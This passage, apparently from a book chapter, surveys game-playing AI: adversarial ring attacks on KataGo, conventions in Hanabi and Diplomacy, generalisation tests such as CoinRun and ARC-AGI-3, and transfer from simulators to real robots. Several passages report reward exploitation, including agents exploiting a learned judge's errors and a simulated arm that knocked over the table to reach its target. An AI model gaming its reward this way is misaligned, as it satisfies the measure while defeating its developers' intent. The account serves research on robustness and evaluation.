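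In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. To beat KataGo, the opponent builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones from outside. Those stones now form a ring, and KataGo fails to detect in time that the whole ring is in danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before losing the ring.

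Wang and colleagues found this trick by training an agent against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with older, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as the agent improved. The agent learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first successful agent tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points, which ended the game early, but this worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. After the researchers blocked the passing trick with a simple rule, further training produced the ring attack, which took about 14 per cent as much computation to train as KataGo.

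People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the agent's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online in more than 90 per cent of games. The player also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

More search makes KataGo harder to trick, but only slowly. The agent won 82 per cent of games when KataGo examined a million positions per move and 72 per cent when it examined ten million. Examining ten million would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Each figure comes from only 50 games, but the win rate fell by about 7.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in search. At that rate, reducing the agent's win rate to 50 per cent would take about 900 times more search, or over a month per move.

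KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker, but a retrained attacker could still beat it with a variation of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested newer versions of KataGo and two more defences. The table gives the results from both studies. In every row with a defence, the attacker is new or retrained.

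| Program under attack | Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | training from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | added positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' KataGo | nine rounds against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
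| Tseng and colleagues' new program | a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attacker in the third row won only 27 per cent of games at 65,536 positions per move, so the defence had made that attack harder, but KataGo was still vulnerable to new ones. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at a lower search setting, without using a ring. KataGo repeatedly played moves that gave away two stones and relied on taking one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal.

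For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had faced, but the ninth attacker still won 42 per cent of games against the final version. In the last experiment, they built a program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts directly. The ring attack still worked, which makes the self-play training a more likely cause.

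These experiments show that coverage can fail even with an enormous supply of games. Self-play rarely produces ring attacks, because the attacker must play badly for most of the game. Adding examples helps, but the rings vary in size, shape and position, and the network does not generalise between them as people do. The results also form a cycle like those in StarCraft, because the attacker beats KataGo, amateurs beat the attacker, and KataGo beats the amateurs. KataGo, though strong, therefore cannot be playing an equilibrium strategy.

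More computation might still solve the problem if it were used to find attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Ways to produce varied attackers with less computation would make longer contests practical. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) instead uses programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive. A proof covers every possible reply, so no opponent can find a trick that breaks it, but each proof applies only to a particular problem.

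### Hanabi and the need for shared conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players build a sequence from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. They share one score of up to 25. Players can see each other's cards but not their own. On a turn, a player can use one of a limited supply of hints to tell another player which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Experienced players use conventions to communicate more than the hint literally states, such as assuming that a hint about a single card means it is safe to play.

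A computer can run and score Hanabi easily, and self-play agents score about 24 points when they play with copies of themselves. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues at Facebook paired agents that had trained separately with the same method, and the average score fell to about 2.5. Each agent had developed its own conventions in training, so a red hint might mean "play your newest card" to one agent and "throw away your oldest" to another.

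The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not cover this situation. In those games, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable: if strategies x₁ and y₁ form an equilibrium, and so do x₂ and y₂, then x₁ and y₂ also form one, with the same expected result. A player therefore doesn't need to know which equilibrium the opponent learned. In Hanabi, two pairs can each play perfectly together but fail when they swap partners. More self-play may make an agent better at using its own conventions without making them any more familiar to a stranger.

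Hu and colleagues reduced the problem with a method called *other-play*. Instead of maximising the score J(π, π) that policy π gets with an exact copy, it maximises

the average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where φ randomly relabels the colours as one of the partners sees them. The rules treat all five colours alike, so relabelling makes no difference to the game. But an agent can no longer rely on "red means play", because its partner may see that hint as blue. Conventions that depend on number or on the order of the cards still work.

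Combining this with an extra task, in which agents predicted the status of their own cards, raised the score between separately trained agents to about 22. Twenty people from a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary self-play agent. The method therefore helped with people, even though the agent had trained without them. They still scored much lower with the agent than it did with copies of itself, because knowing that colours are interchangeable does not tell an agent which other conventions people use.

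### Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War and try to capture a majority of the map's 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack usually needs support from another unit, so players have to form alliances, which they may later betray.

In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy without data from human games. They used a form of the game without conversation, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version. In the full seven-player game, it developed a style that was incompatible with that of agents trained on human play, and it did poorly among them.

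A player in a seven-player game cannot guarantee even an average result, because good play may not save a player when the other six combine against them. A policy that is part of an equilibrium with six copies of itself can also do badly when the other players behave differently. To do well, an agent has to make moves that people recognise as friendly or threatening.

The next agents from the same group, called Diplodocus, learned by self-play but started from a policy that imitated people. Their training rewarded good results while penalising departures from human play. In a simplified form, the agent chooses its policy π to maximise

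E[u] − λ · KL(π‖τ)

where E[u] is its expected result, τ (tau) is the policy imitating people, and KL measures how far π departs from it. The constant λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ). Suppose people choose one move 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, but the second has an expected result 0.1 higher. With λ = 0.1 the agent chooses the second move about 23 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.01 it does so nearly always.

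In 2022, 62 people of varying ability played in a 200-game Diplomacy tournament that included two Diplodocus agents. Both agents had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. Later that year Meta announced Cicero, which also negotiated in writing. Meta trained its language model on messages from about 40,000 human games. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

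These successes used self-play, but they also needed a large amount of data on human behaviour. The map gave an exact result at the end of each game, but a simulator containing only copies of the agent could not show how people would interpret the agent's messages.

### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game first released in 1987. The player descends through roughly 50 levels to find an amulet, then must carry it out and offer it to a god. The program generates new levels for every game, and death is permanent. A complete game may take tens of thousands of moves, so the final reward is too remote for an untrained agent to find by chance.

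The game also awards points along the way, and simulators can run it quickly. But an agent can gain points by killing weak monsters near the surface without learning to survive further down. The difficulty is therefore mainly in the fit and scale premises, because researchers need a training method that lets an agent learn from many short games how to finish a long one.

In a contest in 2021, the best handwritten program had a median score nearly three times that of the best neural network. No entry came close to winning the game. In 2024 Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues doubled the best score for neural networks playing one character, from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000. They started with a network trained to imitate a handwritten program, whose recorded games reached deeper levels. During reinforcement learning, the network spent most of its time near the surface and tended to forget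 what it had learned about those levels. The researchers improved its play by training it to retain that knowledge.

Language models learn written advice about NetHack from their training data, but in early tests they struggled to use it. In BALROG, a 2024 collection of game tests, the best model scored only about 1.5 per cent on a scale of progress through the game. It sometimes made fatal mistakes, such as eating rotten food, that it could identify as mistakes when asked directly. Those models are two years old, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do, but it does show that a model can know a rule of the game without reliably acting on it.

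### Games with human judges

When no rule decides the winner, as in a debate or storytelling contest, developers can train another network to predict the judges' decisions and use its predictions as rewards. This makes the result computable, but it changes the game because the agent is now rewarded according to predictions of the judges' decisions, which may be wrong for unfamiliar answers.

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo by training an agent against a fixed version of its network, and the agent found positions that the network badly misjudged. An agent trained to score well with a fixed judge can find similar errors, and more training gives it more chances to do so. Developers can ask people to rate the new answers and retrain the judge, but each round requires human work.

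Open conversation, such as Turing's imitation game, also needs a simulated person. An agent can practice with a language model in that role, but it may adapt to habits of the model that real people do not share. Cicero had an easier task because Diplomacy's rules determined the winner, whatever the players had said to each other.

### Commercial games that run in real time

Some commercial games have clear results but do not come with a fast training simulator. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents built for a single game, including the racing program Gran Turismo Sophy. Sony's developers trained Sophy on PlayStation 4 consoles, which ran the game only in real time. They used several consoles, each with many cars on the track, and collected more than 45,000 hours of driving in about ten days. Sophy learned to lap faster than the best human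 drivers, and in October 2021 a team of four Sophy cars beat four top human drivers.

Racing also has rules of sportsmanship that are hard to express as a score. Human stewards judge from the circumstances whether a driver caused a collision. Sony's developers approximated those judgments with penalties for various kinds of contact. Penalties that were too small made Sophy drive aggressively, while ones that were too large could make it so timid that other drivers passed it easily. Running consoles in parallel gave Sophy enough driving time, but the developers still had to work out the right penalties themselves.

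League of Legends, a team game much like Dota 2, has the same real-time problem on a larger scale. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of Dota 2 in about ten months. Matching that pace in League of Legends without speeding up the game would require about 54,000 copies running day and night. This would be expensive but possible if the game's owner, Riot Games, allowed it.

A large choice of characters need not be a permanent barrier either. Luo and colleagues describe an agent for Honor of Kings, a similar mobile game, that learned to handle more varied teams through a curriculum of self-play. Its developers first trained separate networks on fixed teams, then combined those networks' skills in one network and continued training it with mixed teams. The agent could play 40 heroes, more than twice as many as OpenAI Five, and beat professional players.

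On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human League of Legends team. Sheep Esports reported that the reigning world champions, T1, accepted and that a co-founder of Riot Games offered to discuss it. According to GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*, Musk's conditions were that Grok watch the monitor through a camera and react and click no faster than a person. Musk said that Grok 5 was designed to play any game by reading its instructions.

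xAI expected to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Financial News' *Faker, Let’s Compete* (2025). But the match was still only a proposal in International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* (2026), published that spring, and no report of a result has followed. The challenge therefore provides no evidence about whether an AI can beat T1. A win by a model that had only read the instructions would also be a different achievement from mastering the game through millions of training matches.

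### What more computation can and cannot supply

In the cases below, a computer can run the game and compute the result. The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation that play requires, or finding a method that makes good use of that play.

| Game | What additional computation could provide |
|---|---|
| StarCraft II | More varied opponents, including ones that play for the late game |
| Go | More attackers to expose weaknesses that self-play misses |
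| NetHack | More games, with a method that preserves skills for deeper levels |
| League of Legends | More copies of the game, if Riot Games permits them |

More of the same training will not necessarily solve these compute problems. The Go results give reason to doubt that it would, since KataGo had already played an enormous number of games against itself. A developer may have to use the extra computation to train against different opponents or from better starting positions.

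Hanabi with strangers and Diplomacy with people lack a complete simulator, because the other players' conventions are part of the environment. Recordings of human play can fill some of that gap, as they did for Diplodocus and Cicero. Debates and storytelling contests lack a computable result, and a conversation game may lack both a simulator and a computable result. Before training an agent on these games, developers need a good enough model of the players or judges, and the agent will learn to exploit any mistake in that model.

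## Whether a trained player can handle a changed or unfamiliar game

KataGo lost to ring attacks on the board and under the rules it had trained with. A player may also have to cope with altered rules, or learn a new game about as quickly as a person would. François Chollet regards this ability, rather than skill at one game, as evidence of intelligence.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

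Chollet set out his argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task, as Shannon did with his formula for scoring chess positions, or by giving the system more experience. With unlimited amounts of either, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still fail at anything new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. Without the weights he attaches to different tasks and levels of skill, his measure is roughly

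intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Priors are what the system knows at the start. Generalisation difficulty is high when a simple solution that works in training would be of little use in later situations. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play Go equally well, one after 10,000 games and the other after five million. The first is more intelligent on this measure because it needed less experience.

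The definition does not by itself support Chollet's harsher verdict that researchers learn nothing from another victory in a game. That would require training to cover the game so densely that the program never had to generalise, and Ataraxos's training did not cover Stratego that densely. Its wins are evidence that it can generalise within Stratego, but not that it could learn another game. It also played better than DeepNash after less practice, which is progress by Chollet's own measure. A victory is uninformative mainly when nobody reports how much practice and built-in knowledge went into it.

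Other researchers have questioned the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) raises the practical problem of how to weigh priors against experience when comparing two learners. For example, people may be born with some structure for learning language, and nobody knows how many hours of practice that is worth.

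### Small changes to a familiar game

In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built a game called CoinRun to test whether agents could handle new levels. The player runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right, avoiding obstacles and monsters. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on a fixed set and test them on others. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and a gap remained even with 16,000, although each agent trained for 256 million steps. Agents that got a new level in every training game did best on the test levels.

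In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents memorised small sets of levels in almost all the games, and in many cases they had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they played new ones as well as familiar ones.

Since a program can generate levels easily, developers can increase this kind of robustness, like skill, through more training. But more levels help only with features that vary between them. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, and agents trained on the original levels usually ran past it to the end. Running to the right had always earned the same reward as fetching the coin, so training had not taught them to distinguish the two.

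Most tests of robustness make a game harder, which lowers people's scores too. In 2025, Quentin Delfosse and colleagues made Atari games easier. In ordinary *Pong*, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down. In one altered version, the paddle stops after returning the ball, which should make the computer easier to beat. Trained agents did much worse because they had been using the position of the computer's paddle to infer where the ball was. The researchers found large drops in performance across several training algorithms and network designs, whereas people coped well with the simplified games.

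These results count against the trained policies more than against the training methods. An agent that practised against both moving and motionless paddles would probably learn to follow the ball. But developers have to think of each change in advance, while a person who has played the normal version can adjust to a motionless opponent straight away.

### Training on many games

Developers can also vary the whole game during training. Luo and colleagues warn against confusing this with reusing a training method. DreamerV3, for instance, used the same training settings for more than 150 tasks but trained a new world model and policy for each, so nothing it learned in one game helped it in another.

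DeepMind trained a single policy on many games in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world it presented in 2021. A program generated both the terrain and the goals, such as holding a purple sphere near a yellow pyramid or staying out of an opponent's sight. Each agent in the final group played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds during 200 billion training steps. The agents then earned some reward in every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for people. They could also take part in handmade games DeepMind had kept out of training, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Earning some reward is a low standard, and the agents often met it by trying things until something worked. But with 30 minutes of further training, they could learn some complex new tasks that agents starting from random weights could not learn at all.

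Its successor, AdA (2023), played in a new version of XLand, where it had to discover hidden rules about what happened when objects touched. For example, two objects might combine into a third that the agent needed. AdA got several attempts at each task. Its weights stayed fixed during these attempts, but its memory lasted from one to the next, so it could experiment early on and use the results later. DeepMind trained it on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. On 30 handmade tasks that it had not seen, AdA improved within a few minutes, at about the same rate as people.

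AdA complicates Chollet's argument, because the skill it gained from all this practice was the ability to learn new tasks quickly. Chollet could reply that the practice counts among AdA's priors when it starts a new task, which would lower its score. That fits his definition, but it makes the score depend on where we draw the line between training and test. The result is also limited because every task used the same controls and the same kind of room and objects, so AdA never had to learn a game that worked in an entirely different way.

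More recent systems play commercial games. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, combines the language model Gemini with training in a range of 3D games. It watches the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. The first SIMA completed 31 per cent of complex tasks, compared with 71 per cent for people, and DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's performance. SIMA 2 also did better than the first SIMA in games it had not trained on, including the Viking survival game *ASKA*. However, a user tells SIMA 2 what to do, so it does not have to work out the aim of the game.

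NitroGen, from the chipmaker Nvidia, learned by imitation instead of trial and error. Loïc Magne and colleagues collected 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, choosing recordings in which the player had put a picture of the controller on the screen. A program read the button presses from that picture, so nobody had to label the actions by hand. When the researchers adapted NitroGen to games outside its training set, its success rate was up to 52 per cent higher than that of a network trained from scratch. This is clear evidence that a trained policy can carry something useful from one game to another. But NitroGen still needed examples from the new game, and because the 52 per cent gain is relative, the success rates themselves may have been low.

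### Training on games to improve at mathematics

Some researchers have trained language models on games and then tested them on other subjects. In SPIRAL (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues had a model play simple text games against itself and learn from the results. One was Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one card from a three-card deck and can bet a single chip. After training on this game alone, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, scored an average of 8.6 points higher on mathematics tests and 8.4 points higher on tests of general reasoning. Training the model to imitate 25,000 expert games helped less.

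Liu and colleagues found that the model had learned habits useful in both poker and mathematics, such as going through cases one at a time and calculating expected values. For example, a player who must pay one chip to compete for a pot of three should pay if the chance of winning is above one in four. The two seats in Kuhn poker have different chances of winning, so SPIRAL subtracts a separate expected result for each seat, much as AlphaGo's policy gradient subtracted v. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and its mathematics score fell.

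*Play to Generalize*, also from 2025, reported a similar effect with pictures. Yunfei Xie and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights to play the arcade game *Snake* and to work out how far an object had turned between two images. Its average score on visual mathematics problems rose by about three points, to slightly above that of a comparable model trained directly on such problems.

These gains may not all come from the content of the games. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards for its answers. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. Evidently some kinds of training can bring out abilities that a Qwen model already has, and playing poker might partly work this way.

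SPIRAL also reported that a model already trained extensively in reasoning gained only 2 points on average, which suggests that much of the larger gain consisted of things such a model already does. But a later version of the study reported improvements in Llama models as well as Qwen ones, which is unexpected given the findings about random rewards. Some of the tests are also small. The American AIME competition has 15 questions per paper and researchers usually combine two papers, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The evidence favours some real transfer from games to mathematics, but training directly on mathematics problems is still the more obvious way to improve a model's mathematics.

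### A proposal to test AI on the most popular games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that victories in games have given a misleading picture of progress. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary by the university's engineering school, explains why they thought that each of the main approaches fell short:

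- Agents trained by reinforcement learning become experts in the exact situations they practised, and a change in colours or positions can be enough to defeat them.
- Programs that search ahead adapt more easily to new rules, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide.
- Language models do badly at unfamiliar games, and when they do well at familiar ones it is often because developers have added software for that game to interpret the screen, manage memory and carry out actions.

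NYU Tandon suggests that the weakness of language models probably comes from their training data, which is mostly text and contains few records of what happened after each action in a game. Programming is an exception because it resembles a game that the models have practised extensively, with clear rules and immediate feedback from tests.

The proposed test is to learn a new game in about the time a skilled person would need, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure to it or a vast amount of simulated play. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes a more specific version, in which one system would have to play any of the top 100 games on the Steam store or Apple's App Store. Togelius and colleagues wrote that this was a challenge "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". They also wrote that when a language model plays a game it has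 not seen, "the result is almost certain failure". In the NYU Tandon interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said of language models that "they absolutely suck". He had recently adapted an older collection of test games for them.

Some agents already learn within the limit of "tens of hours", at least for simple games. EfficientZero needs two hours per Atari game. Popular Science cites an agent driven by curiosity that finished a game after four million key presses, or about 37 hours, where a person usually understands even new mechanics in under ten. DreamerV3's 58 days of *Minecraft* would exceed the limit. The variety of the games is the harder part of the test, because the same system would have to learn commercial titles that may involve long stories, real-time fights, puzzles and unclear aims.

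### ARC-AGI-3

The claim that language models are bound to fail at unfamiliar games became outdated within months. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games launched in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* describes how the foundation set up a game studio to make 135 of them. The games are turn-based, use a two-dimensional grid and come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the aim is and how to reach it. The designers used only what they call core knowledge, such as the idea that a screen contains separate objects, so that knowledge of language or culture would not help. People can solve all the games.

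Januschewsky (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the name of the measure, relative human action efficiency, which compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by a panel of human testers. Under the rules published at the launch, the score for a completed level is

(human actions / model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If people need 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing. Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, which means that a model that solves only the first level scores at most 4.8 per cent.

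In spring 2026, no major company's model had reached 1 per cent. The table shows some results ARC Prize has listed since then.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% |
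| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100.00% |

The scores depend partly on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, in a run that cost $26,000. It scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, in a run that cost $19,000. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2's perfect score also required an adapter.

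Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the score to the harness software. OpenAI had published support for that view five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It described a six-level game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 solved all six once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history.

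But both settings are general ways of giving a model a better memory, and neither contains any information about the games, unlike the game-specific software that Togelius and colleagues criticised. The people in the comparison could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Even the lower score of 62.7 per cent was more than twice the best result on the list before September.

Astra was also efficient, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. The result is a kind of world model, but Astra writes it in symbols during play, without the long training that DreamerV3 needed.

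Smaller systems have made progress too. Each year the foundation runs a competition for programs that must work without internet access and on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 per cent. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard by running an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a short burst of actions, then keeps written notes of which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so whatever the agent learned about them was in those notes.

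Language models can learn some unfamiliar games without software written for each one, and the best models need no more actions than people. These results contradict several sceptical claims. An open language model with a good note-taking system also closed much of the gap, which casts doubt on NYU Tandon's suggestion that closing it would probably require entirely new architectures.

Whether the results satisfy Chollet's definition of intelligence is less clear. Counting actions measures experience within the game but not what the model knew beforehand, and GPT-6 had learned from an enormous amount of text and other training. Developers can also train models on similar puzzles, even if the test games stay secret. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection, that Chollet's tests may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.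 Scores on ARC Prize's own list give this objection some support. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier test with static puzzles, but only 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra was probably a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built symbolic models, which he had recommended for years, but wrote that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was. He expected it to work best where a program can check the answer and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. Outsiders know little about how OpenAI trained the model, so they cannot tell how much practice in games or similar environments contributed to the result.

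### Popular games and repeated practice

ARC-AGI-3's games are small, abstract and turn-based. AI GameStore's are closer to the games people choose to play. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI GAMESTORE* that the best test of general intelligence would cover every game people could invent and enjoy, because games exercise nearly all human skills. As a first step, they had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular titles from Steam and the App Store. People then played these versions and asked for corrections. Each game took about half an hour to produce.

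The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. They also tested seven AI models, pausing the games every second so that a model could look at recent screenshots, update its notes and choose its next actions. Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100, limited the models' scores to between 1 and 10,000, and combined them with a geometric mean. The best model's combined score was 8.5.

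A geometric mean gives a lot of weight to complete failures. A model that got 1 point in 35 games and 25 in the other 65 would have an ordinary mean of 16.6 but a geometric mean of 8.1. The actual results had a similar distribution. The models made almost no progress in 30 to 40 per cent of the games, and in most of the others they reached 10 to 30 per cent of the human score. They did worst in games that demanded memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. They beat the median player in a few easy games, where a simple strategy was enough.

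The models in this test included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are about a year old. The models of early 2026 also failed at ARC-AGI-3, which tests some of the same abilities, so current models would probably do much better at AI GameStore. How much better is harder to guess, because many AI GameStore games involve movement and timing that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. Two minutes of play also reveals little about learning over tens of hours, which is what Togelius and colleagues wanted to test.

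Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested learning over a longer period. It used *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The part used for the test takes a person two to four hours. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received the rulebook and played that part up to 30 times. Epoch AI told them that only the last fifth of the games would count and encouraged them to take notes. An experienced human player can achieve about 20 of the 21 objectives. The models started well below that, though probably above most beginners, and showed almost no improvement with practice.

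This was partly because the models experimented too little. Players choose a deck of 24 cards before each game, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. A player with 24 practice games should try many decks, but the models kept returning to a few. They also chased objectives while ignoring threats, which used up their cards. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way, and a random player loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. A written strategy guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though Epoch AI later found that a guide with more specific steps helped more.

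All three models came out before GPT-6, and Epoch AI acknowledged that a different set-up might have produced better results. Still, the experiment tested whether a model can build up skill over dozens of long games, where it has to decide which lessons to keep. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure this, and a model that can work out the rules of a small puzzle within one session may still fail at it. Epoch AI thought that focused training would probably improve performance at *Earthborne Rangers* and similar games, and that AI companies had not made it a priority. If so, developers could train models in this skill too, whereas a person can learn the game from the rulebook and some evenings of play.

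## From simulators to machines in the physical world

No simulator reproduces the physical world exactly, so a robot trained in one always meets slightly different conditions when it starts work. Whether success in simulation carries over depends partly on what people try to transfer. A trained policy may work in the new setting without changes. A training method may produce a new policy that works there. Engineering knowledge, such as how to spread training over thousands of processors, may help even when the method has to change.

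### What critics and defenders had in mind

Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, told VentureBeat in January 2022 that game-playing systems had created no real value outside their games. A program that mastered chess, he said, had just become good at chess. He was thinking mainly of policies and did not deny that methods can transfer, since he accepted that games had given researchers some interesting ideas.

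In February 2018 Irpan expressed doubts about deep reinforcement learning. He looked for products that relied on it and found only two projects, both at Google. One reduced the power use of data centres and the other designed neural networks. He also pointed out that Boston Dynamics' walking robots, which some people assumed had learned by trial and error, used classical control techniques. Late that year UnHerd quoted the journalist Karen Hao, who thought algorithms developed on games were too fragile for anything but narrow, predictable environments.

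Hassabis's 2018 defence of games was also about methods, and Brockman's claim of the same year covered only problems that people can simulate at a large enough scale. Policies rarely transfer from a game to a machine. AlphaZero's chess network cannot even play checkers, though VentureBeat mentions researchers in Finland who reported transferring skills learned in the video game *Doom* to a real robot. Methods have transferred much better. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, also trained a robot hand and several racing drones. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI also reused OpenAI Five's training software for the hand. The hand accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice, compared with 45,000 for Dota 2.

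### How simulators differ from reality

Reinforcement learning tends to exploit a simulator's errors. Suppose a drone could fly a lap in 1,000 different ways, all of which take ten seconds in reality. If the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount, typically a tenth of a second, the best-looking one will appear about 0.3 seconds faster than average. Training will favour it, although it is really no faster than the others and may depend on a force that does not exist. Irpan passes on a story about a simulated arm that had to reach a point above a table. Nobody had fixed the table in place, and the policy learned to knock it over, which moved the target to the arm.

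Delay is another source of error. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone called Swift that takes 40 milliseconds to turn what it senses into a command. At its top speed of about 22 metres a second, it travels nearly 90 centimetres in that time. If it were trained in a simulator without the delay, it would start its turns too late.

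Cameras and other sensors can cause even larger errors. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to judge a cube's orientation from simulated pictures. When the pictures did not vary in lighting, colours and camera position, the network's error was 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images. This was no better than random guessing, which would be off by about 127 degrees on average.

Simulators leave out some events that affect real machines. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that a camera cable on their racing drone bent during hard manoeuvres and touched other electronics, which spoiled between 8 and 75 per cent of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone's accelerometer also reached its limit of 16 g and gave false readings, which caused several crashes. In 2018 the roboticist Chelsea Finn told Quanta Magazine that simulators failed to capture the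 details of contact between surfaces, so a robot would need real practice to screw on a bottle cap.

Engineers can measure the machine and correct the simulator, or train a policy that tolerates the simulator's errors. Most successful projects have done some of both.

### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, in the hope that it will treat the real world as one more version. It works as follows:

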